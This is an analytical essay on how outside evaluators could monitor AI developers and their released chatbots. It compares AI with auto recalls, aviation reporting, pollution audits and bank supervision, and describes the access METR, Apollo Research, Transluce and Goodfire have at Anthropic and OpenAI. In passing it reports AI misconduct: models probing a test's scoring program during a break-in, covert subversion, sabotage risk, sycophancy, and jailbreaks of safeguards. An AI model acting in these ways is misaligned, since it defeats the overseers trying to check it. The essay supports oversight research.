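The problem recurred, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another had an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The order became public six days later, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls that week, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.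 One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix.

Waymo's safety comparison could not have revealed this fault, because its human crash rates leave out freeways and, according to Waymo, the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. The federal order requires a report only when there is a crash, so neither measure would count a car that drove at speed past road workers without hitting them.

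Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed. Much of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, which could document violations without Waymo's help because its buses carry cameras.

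Such faults should be measured per situation in which they can occur, not per mile. To judge the fix, an investigator would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after it, and how many they passed illegally. Waymo could probably work this out from its cars' sensor records, but an outsider with only the published mileage could not. Similarly, a chatbot's monitor would measure wrong doses as a share of answers to questions about doses, not of all conversations.

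### Why early-warning reports missed a faulty switch

GM's faulty ignition switches show what can happen when a regulator receives mostly totals. In the early 2000s, GM began fitting several small cars with a switch that could slip out of the "run" position if a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. When it slipped, the engine and power steering cut out and the airbags would not inflate. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, roughly a decade after its engineers first saw the problem. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

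Congress had created an early-warning system in 2000 to catch this kind of defect. Every quarter, manufacturers sent NHTSA counts of complaints, warranty claims and other reports, sorted by car part, along with brief details of claims about deaths and injuries. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, examined why the system had failed.

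The categories were too broad, and NHTSA gave manufacturers little guidance on using them. A company could reasonably file a stalled engine and a failed airbag under different headings, even if one switch had caused both. NHTSA did not check whether the companies' data were complete or accurate. Its analysts did not follow standard statistical practice, so they could not tell a meaningful trend from random variation. NHTSA's investigators considered the data of little use.

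More detailed evidence didn't help when the regulator's staff didn't understand it. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to inflate. NHTSA had his report, but its staff missed the connection. That year, an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars, and the agency decided against it.

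GM's records made the fault harder to find. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM's investigators later couldn't understand why newer cars had fewer failures, since the records showed the same part in all of them. An expert working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found the difference. An AI developer would cause the same confusion by changing a model or filter without changing its version number.

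A company can also leave reports out. Honda failed to send NHTSA 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, which made its cars look safer in the early-warning data than they were. It paid $70 million in penalties.

### How aviation gets people to report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

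The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports a year later. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA, whose analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing the report. If the person files within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for the mistake. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it excludes anyone who broke the rules in the previous five years.

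The scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Like reports of side effects, they come only from people who choose to send them, so NASA warns against using them to calculate how often something happens.

Flight data fill part of this gap. Many airlines download records from every flight and search them for set warning signs, such as a plane that is still flying too fast shortly before landing. The search finds problems that pilots may not have noticed or may prefer not to mention, and the airline can work out how often they occur because it knows how many landings it made. A trusted colleague, often from the pilots' union, can ask the crew what happened without giving managers the crew's names. FAA rules generally bar the agency from using these data to punish pilots or airlines, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Since 2007 a programme run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation,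 has combined data from many airlines so that they can learn from one another's near misses.

Stricter rules apply to accidents, which airlines must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. Its investigators take custody of the flight recorders, whose protected memory can survive a crash, and read the data themselves. The manufacturer provides experts but doesn't choose which parts of the recording the investigators see. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, data from the flight recorder soon pointed to an automatic system that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated part of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees.

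Flying has become much safer since airlines and regulators began to combine these sources. In 1997 the US government and the industry set up a joint team to study accidents and flight data, aiming to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% in ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Some of the improvement came from better warnings of terrain and other aircraft, and from better pilot training. But the joint team used accident reports and flight data to choose many of its improvements, so surveillance probably contributed a good deal.

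The period ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined existing records of flights there from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they had been less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data before the accident but had not acted on the pattern.

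### Making a developer's records trustworthy

Airbag deployments and hospital visits make good triggers for a report because a company can't easily dispute that they happened, whereas it could much more easily dispute "serious harm from a chatbot". An AI developer and its monitor could agree in advance on equally clear events: a customer reports that someone went to hospital, a safety filter stops working for more than ten minutes, or the developer withdraws an update. Each would lead to a report within a fixed time, before anyone decided who was at fault. Waymo's freeway incidents suggest that the list should also include near misses.

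Unlike flight recordings, chatbot logs are not kept in an armoured box, but the developer could make tampering obvious with little effort. Every night, it could put the day's logs through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one word in the file produces a completely different string. The developer would send only the string to the monitor, so no private conversation would leave the company. If the monitor later inspected that day's logs, it could recalculate the string and compare it with the original to see whether anyone had edited them.

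This wouldn't reveal a conversation that the developer left out before calculating the string. Someone else's copy could reveal it, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did for Waymo. If the pharmacy chain kept its own record of each conversation's number and time, the monitor could pick 100 conversations at random from that record and ask the developer to produce them. Users at home rarely keep such records, so this check would work best for business customers.

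Developers' employees would need protection too. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and any of them could have told NHTSA. An engineer who accidentally switches off a filter should be able to report the mistake to an outside body within ten days without losing her job. As in aviation, the protection would cover her honest mistake but not a manager's decision to hide it.

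## What access have AI developers given outside monitors?

An outside monitor needs the developer's permission to pick conversations at random from a chatbot's logs or ask an engineer why a filter failed. By early December 2026, Anthropic had given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff, with no end date, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations for narrower pilots. Both companies allowed much more access than they had a year earlier, but none of these arrangements clearly covers the public's use of a released product.

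The law requires little of this access. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models, and that a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A yearly audit falls far short of continuous monitoring, so access like METR's still depends on the developer's consent.

### The terms a year earlier

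In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with the organisations that tested its models before release. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the contract terms were all confidential.

In 2025, Anthropic showed METR a good deal of internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's evaluators read the unredacted argument and a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and they interviewed key employees. Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions publicly. METR found them small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred.

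This was still a review of a case Anthropic had written. For the *Frontier Risk Report* a few months later, METR wrote the questions, and four developers answered them and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR did not need their approval to publish, but it says the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR removed some context without marking each omission, so readers could not always tell where something was missing. During the same period, METR ran a three-week pilot inside Anthropic and found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring.

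### What the companies promised in 2026

Dario Amodei made a more ambitious pledge in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not its competitors followed.

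Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is much easier to satisfy. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could seemingly do that by sending a model to a testing firm for a week.

On 22 September OpenAI set out four areas of work for assessors, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One was the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. These were to cover training, internal use and "external deployment", meaning release to customers. Another was the safeguards around a model, including whether they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them). Both areas would have suited a monitor of released products, but the pilots that OpenAI announced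 eight weeks later began with training and internal use.

### What the agreements allow

The table compares Anthropic's METR arrangement, which began in October, with the four that OpenAI announced on 16 November. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
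| Duration | No end date | 4 months | First phase of a pilot | 6 weeks from early December | Pilot |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | The internal workings of models |
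| Contact with employees | – | Pre-approved employees; others only after telling OpenAI | – | A point of contact for disagreements | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction rights | Any non-public information, in the November reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
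| Publication | Risk assessments | Two reports | – | One report, with results on released models only | Findings as the work goes on |
| Released products | Not the stated purpose | Tests of some public models, not public traffic | No | Tests of released models, not public traffic | No |

The six METR employees at Anthropic work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Of the evaluators in the table, they have the broadest access and are the only ones with no departure date. If Anthropic agreed, they could start examining a released product without negotiating new access to its offices.

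OpenAI gave each of its assessors a more specific task. Apollo Research is looking for subversion, in which a model works covertly against its developer's intentions. It will examine whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz also quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

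Goodfire's work is harder to describe as outside monitoring. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but the public would learn only the results that Goodfire publishes.

Under the terms Transluce negotiated, OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A monitor of released products would need the same right. If a developer did not let it sample conversations from business customers, for example, readers should know that the failure rate it reports covers only home users.

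### What evaluators may publish

According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei proposed that a developer could redact only information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

These categories are narrower than the approval right in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, but "commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal. They also differ from the terms of METR's first reports after it began working inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. As protection, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

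The number of questions people ask a chatbot about medicine doses might count as commercially sensitive, because competitors could learn from it what customers want. Without that number, the public could not know the failure rate. The developer and the monitor could avoid a dispute over this by agreeing in advance that the monitor may always publish certain figures, such as the share of sampled dose answers that were wrong.

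Under a separate OpenAI rule, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it found there. If the records were incomplete, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the account.

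This rule is defensible because employees make mistakes, and one person's casual remark is weak evidence about a company with thousands of staff. But some of the most important facts about a safety failure may exist only in people's memories. Asking for an attestation could also reveal who had talked, especially if only two or three engineers knew about the problem. An agreement could reduce that risk by letting the evaluator submit requests in batches, without naming anyone.

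Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models, even if one turns out to be the most deceptive of those it tests. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so such a finding would at least reach people outside the team that built the model. The ban would matter less to a monitor of released products, although such a monitor might need to compare a public chatbot with its unreleased successor.

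### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They wrote to the company's oversight bodies and, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urged OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give outside monitors employee-like access. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much more limited access. They said they had acted within the norms of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules on contact with outsiders during the investigation. This account of the disputed dismissals comes from the three employees.

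OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four organisations it chose in November. But critics said the new pilots gave outsiders far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

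These restrictions make it harder to discover something nobody thought to ask about. A ban on reading Slack would affect a product monitor too. If engineers had spent a week discussing odd answers about medicines, their messages could show when they first noticed the problem and what they had ruled out, but the official incident report might contain only the final explanation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The claim that the pilots are a first step has some support. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their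 six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access, though they have not settled the details.

Even so, the critics are right about the September promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it can speak freely only to approved colleagues, which would be an unusual restriction for an employee. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

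Anthropic has come closer to what it promised, but Gyges argues that METR has too few people to check a company of Anthropic's size, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The last point applies to every arrangement in the table. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors because it dislikes a report, but an AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can at least decline to renew the arrangement.

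### What the access has produced

On 5 November, METR published its first results from the new arrangement, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Because they concern the company's internal work, the results are evidence of what embedded evaluators can do, but not of how safe Claude is for the public.

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

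Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outside experts might interpret the material differently, but they cannot see it to check.

In 2025, METR had found Anthropic's redactions small. The change is probably due in large part to the subject. The earlier review was about whether two models might sabotage people's work, and much of that evidence could be published without helping a competitor. Evidence about how a company uses AI to build better AI would show competitors much of what they need to catch up. Most evidence about a released product's mistakes would be easier to publish. A competitor gains little from learning that a chatbot sometimes confuses adult and child doses, and could find that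 out by asking the chatbot.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for a review, and METR was able to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says it described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

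The investigation at OpenAI in July and August shows how the length of a visit can limit the results. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site studying how OpenAI's models had behaved. According to Charnock and colleagues, they ended up spending six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits after early drafts of the report exposed gaps. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts. They found that one of the main motives behind the models' behaviour was a drive to find out how the test's scoring program worked. This finding is more useful than a description of the break-in alone, because it points to something in training that OpenAI could try to change.

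Even with the extra days, the evaluators could not question the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. There was far too much material for a few people to read, so the evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A product monitor would also have too much to read every day, but it would have much more time to test its AI agents than the evaluators, who had six days.

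### How long should evaluators stay?

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, write that developers and evaluators can choose a review that lasts a fixed time, continues until the evaluators have answered their questions, or has no end. Fixed visits are easy to plan, but a deadline discourages evaluators from following up surprises they find near the end. An open-ended review avoids that problem, although the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have seen enough.

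If evaluators do not stay permanently, somebody has to decide when they return. A developer that chooses the timing may invite them when it expects a good result. Quarterly visits remove that choice but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors already use, are harder to prepare for. At an AI company, however, someone may have to arrange vetting, devices and access before the evaluators can do anything useful.

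A serious incident or a major change can also trigger a visit. This sends scarce evaluators where they are most needed, provided the developer reports the event. Many triggers would be visible only inside the company, and Cruise's reports on its robotaxi show the risk of letting a company describe its own accident. A product monitor could depend less on the developer by also accepting outside triggers, such as a hospital's report of an overdose.

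Charnock and colleagues favour having evaluators stay inside the developer because developers keep changing their models, tools and monitoring. Evaluators who stay can investigate immediately, without negotiating a new contract or learning the systems again. They can also check that a fix still works after the next update. Inspectors in American slaughterhouses and nuclear power plants already work this way.

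A rough calculation shows how much visits can miss. Suppose evaluators spend v days on site once every T days, and a fault that lasts d days begins on a random day. If d is shorter than the gap between visits, the chance that the fault overlaps with a visit is

(v + d) / T

For a two-week visit every quarter and a five-day fault, like the sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025, this is

(14 + 5) / 91 ≈ 21%

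About four in five such faults would begin and end while the evaluators were away. They might find one in the logs on their next visit, but too late to protect anyone. A fault lasting six weeks, like Claude's server problems that summer, would overlap with a visit about 62% of the time.

The argument for continuous monitoring is weaker for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to withdraw a product. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews may be enough where systems change slowly, but they expect such cases to be uncommon. They also acknowledge that working closely with a developer for a long time could threaten evaluators' independence.

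Their paper focuses on internal use, but it also lists external traffic among the things to examine. Evaluators could read samples of agents' transcripts, test the classifiers that screen them, count how many flags are false alarms, and check how quickly staff dealt with past incidents. An agreement on released products could start from this list.

### How much assurance does the access give?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves, because two evaluators can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds.

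| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
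| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic seems close to what AAL-2 requires, but its November reports covered only one kind of risk. OpenAI's pilots go deeper than the usual pre-release test, though each covers only a few questions. Access alone therefore doesn't determine which level an assessment reaches. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

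The levels are useful for judging claims about released products. If an auditor only checks the arithmetic in a developer's spreadsheet of failure rates, the result deserves little more confidence than the spreadsheet. If the auditor draws its own sample of conversations from the original logs, the developer has fewer chances to mislead it. To rule out serious deception, the auditor would also have to know that the logs were complete. Brundage and colleagues say audits cannot reach the top two levels without further research.

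### Trade secrets, security, lawsuits and staff time

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information from outside evaluators. An evaluator who sits near engineers may overhear how they solved a training problem that a competitor is still stuck on. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company laptops with only the permissions their work requires, logging what they do, and cutting off access quickly if someone misuses it. Evaluators could also work away from unrelated teams, and the company could screen material before it leaves the building. Courts handle similar worries in patent cases by having experts read source code on secure computers that they can't copy it from.

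Evaluators may also change jobs. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar cooling-off period could stop evaluators from going straight to a competitor of the developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough rules, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

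Security is a fair concern, since evaluators can be attacked too. In 2026 METR disclosed two incidents, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents are an argument for working on site with the most sensitive material, because the developer does not have to send credentials or data to another organisation over the internet. For the same reason, a monitor could do much of its work with summaries of the public's conversations, like Clio's, and read the originals only on the developer's machines.

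These controls can go too far if they let the developer read the evaluators' notes, because it will learn which problem they are pursuing before they have finished. Logging is less intrusive when the log records which files an evaluator opened but not what she wrote about them. An independent party could hold the notes and release them only under agreed conditions.

The legal risk is harder to remove. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A family suing over a child's overdose might likewise demand a monitor's report on wrong doses. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about such demands where the law permits, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. The developer could promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues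 also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but developers would be most likely to block the reports the public most needed.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk that evaluators find something embarrassing, since a review that could never do so would be worth little. But a voluntary system is unfair to the companies that take part, because a developer that lets in a monitor may end up with a documented record of failures while a competitor with a worse product has none.

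Hosting evaluators also takes staff time, since someone has to vet them, set up their machines and answer their questions. Much of this is like onboarding a new employee, and a standard contract and a single contact person would reduce the work. Six evaluators are a small burden for a company like Anthropic, especially compared with a serious incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research".

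The burden on the evaluators may be heavier, because few organisations can do this work. METR has six people at Anthropic and has agreed to examine a large training run at OpenAI, while still assessing new models before release. A permanent monitor for ChatGPT or Claude would also need pharmacists, child psychologists and statisticians, and a group set up to study catastrophic risks may not employ them. Several organisations could share the work, but the developer would then have to vet and supervise more outsiders.

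## Does working inside the company compromise the monitor?

The six METR employees at Anthropic share offices with the people whose work they judge, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Evidence from other industries suggests that working this closely can make a monitor too lenient, but that letting the company choose and pay its monitor does more damage. AI developers still choose their monitors and decide whether to invite them back.

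### Five routes to capture

Capture is the drift of a monitor towards serving the interests of the organisation it monitors, and it rarely requires a bribe. Suppose an embedded monitor finds that an update to a chatbot seems to have doubled how often it gives wrong medicine doses. The developer's engineers think her sample was too small. She could defend either publishing now or reading another thousand conversations first, but several things might push her towards waiting.

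| Route | What she might think | Does working inside make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Their fee covers our salaries | No, a remote auditor has the same problem |
| Future contracts or jobs | They may hire us again, or hire me | Somewhat, because she meets the people who do the hiring |
| Friendship and shared outlook | These are careful people, so there is probably an innocent explanation | Yes |
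| Reliance on the developer for information | They understand these data better than I do | Usually not, if she can open the original records herself |
| Fear of losing access | If we embarrass them, we'll see nothing next year | Yes, because she has more to lose |

A tester with only API access has fewer friends at the company and less to lose by criticising it, but sees much less. A remedy for one problem can worsen another. Replacing the monitor every year would limit friendships, but each new monitor would depend on the engineers to explain how the company's systems work.

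### What happened when Gujarat changed how it chose and paid auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and almost nobody trusted the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

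In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
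| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance for the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The engineers came from colleges that could not compete for these audits. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. To set the fees in the second year, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

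score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

Each auditor's score was the average of two averages, one across six water pollutants and the other across three air pollutants. An auditor whose readings matched the engineers' would score zero, and one who made plants look cleaner would score below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

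Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, presumably because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

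Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had independent teams measure pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The largest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

The researchers changed everything together, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat checks would do little if a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

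The old system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could remove the licence of anyone who filed false reports. Neither rule prevented widespread cheating while plants chose and paid the next auditor.

A developer could adapt much of this to a chatbot. A second team can read the same conversations as the monitor and recount the wrong doses, just as a second engineer can test the same chimney. METR's reports often contain broad judgements, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", which are harder to recheck.

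### Examiners who work inside banks

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks. The banks can't choose or dismiss these examiners, so if examiners go easy on a bank, the reason is more likely to be friendship, the hope of a job in finance, or reliance on the bank's staff for information.

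After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with current and former staff, who said people were afraid to contradict their superiors and deferred too much to the banks. Some thought they had to keep a bank friendly to get information they were legally entitled to. One reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

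Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the team raised it with the bank only gently. In another, he pressed her to soften her conclusion that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing her performance, and rejected her allegations. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right.

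The recordings are vivid, but they cover one team at one bank, and listeners heard only a small part of them. Beim's interviews covered more people and suggest the problem extended beyond Goldman. Together, the recordings and interviews are strong evidence that examiners can become too deferential even when they have secure pay and legal powers.

Deferential supervision can still be much better than none. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from the Fed. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each, so a bank among the largest in its district may get more attention than a bank of the same size elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns.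 They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not follow. Savings banks in those states took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and their later failures were more expensive. The banks hadn't caused the move, so this is good evidence that weaker supervision changed their behaviour.

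These studies compare more supervision with less, not examiners who work at a bank with equally busy examiners who visit, so they can't show that working on site itself helps. For AI, they suggest that some capture is worth accepting if the alternative is little outside scrutiny. But part of a bank examiner's influence comes from legal powers that METR doesn't have, so hosting METR could help less.

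### When the company supplies or hires the checker

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own employees check its work. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had delegated part of the aircraft's certification to employees whom Boeing chose, paid and managed. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after an automatic system called MCAS pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

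*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a US House committee's 2020 investigative report, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of complaining about it.

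METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, so the Boeing case is not a close match. It is a better guide to what might happen if a government let AI developers nominate their own engineers to certify safety. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA a say in whom a manufacturer appoints and prohibited managers from interfering with those appointees.

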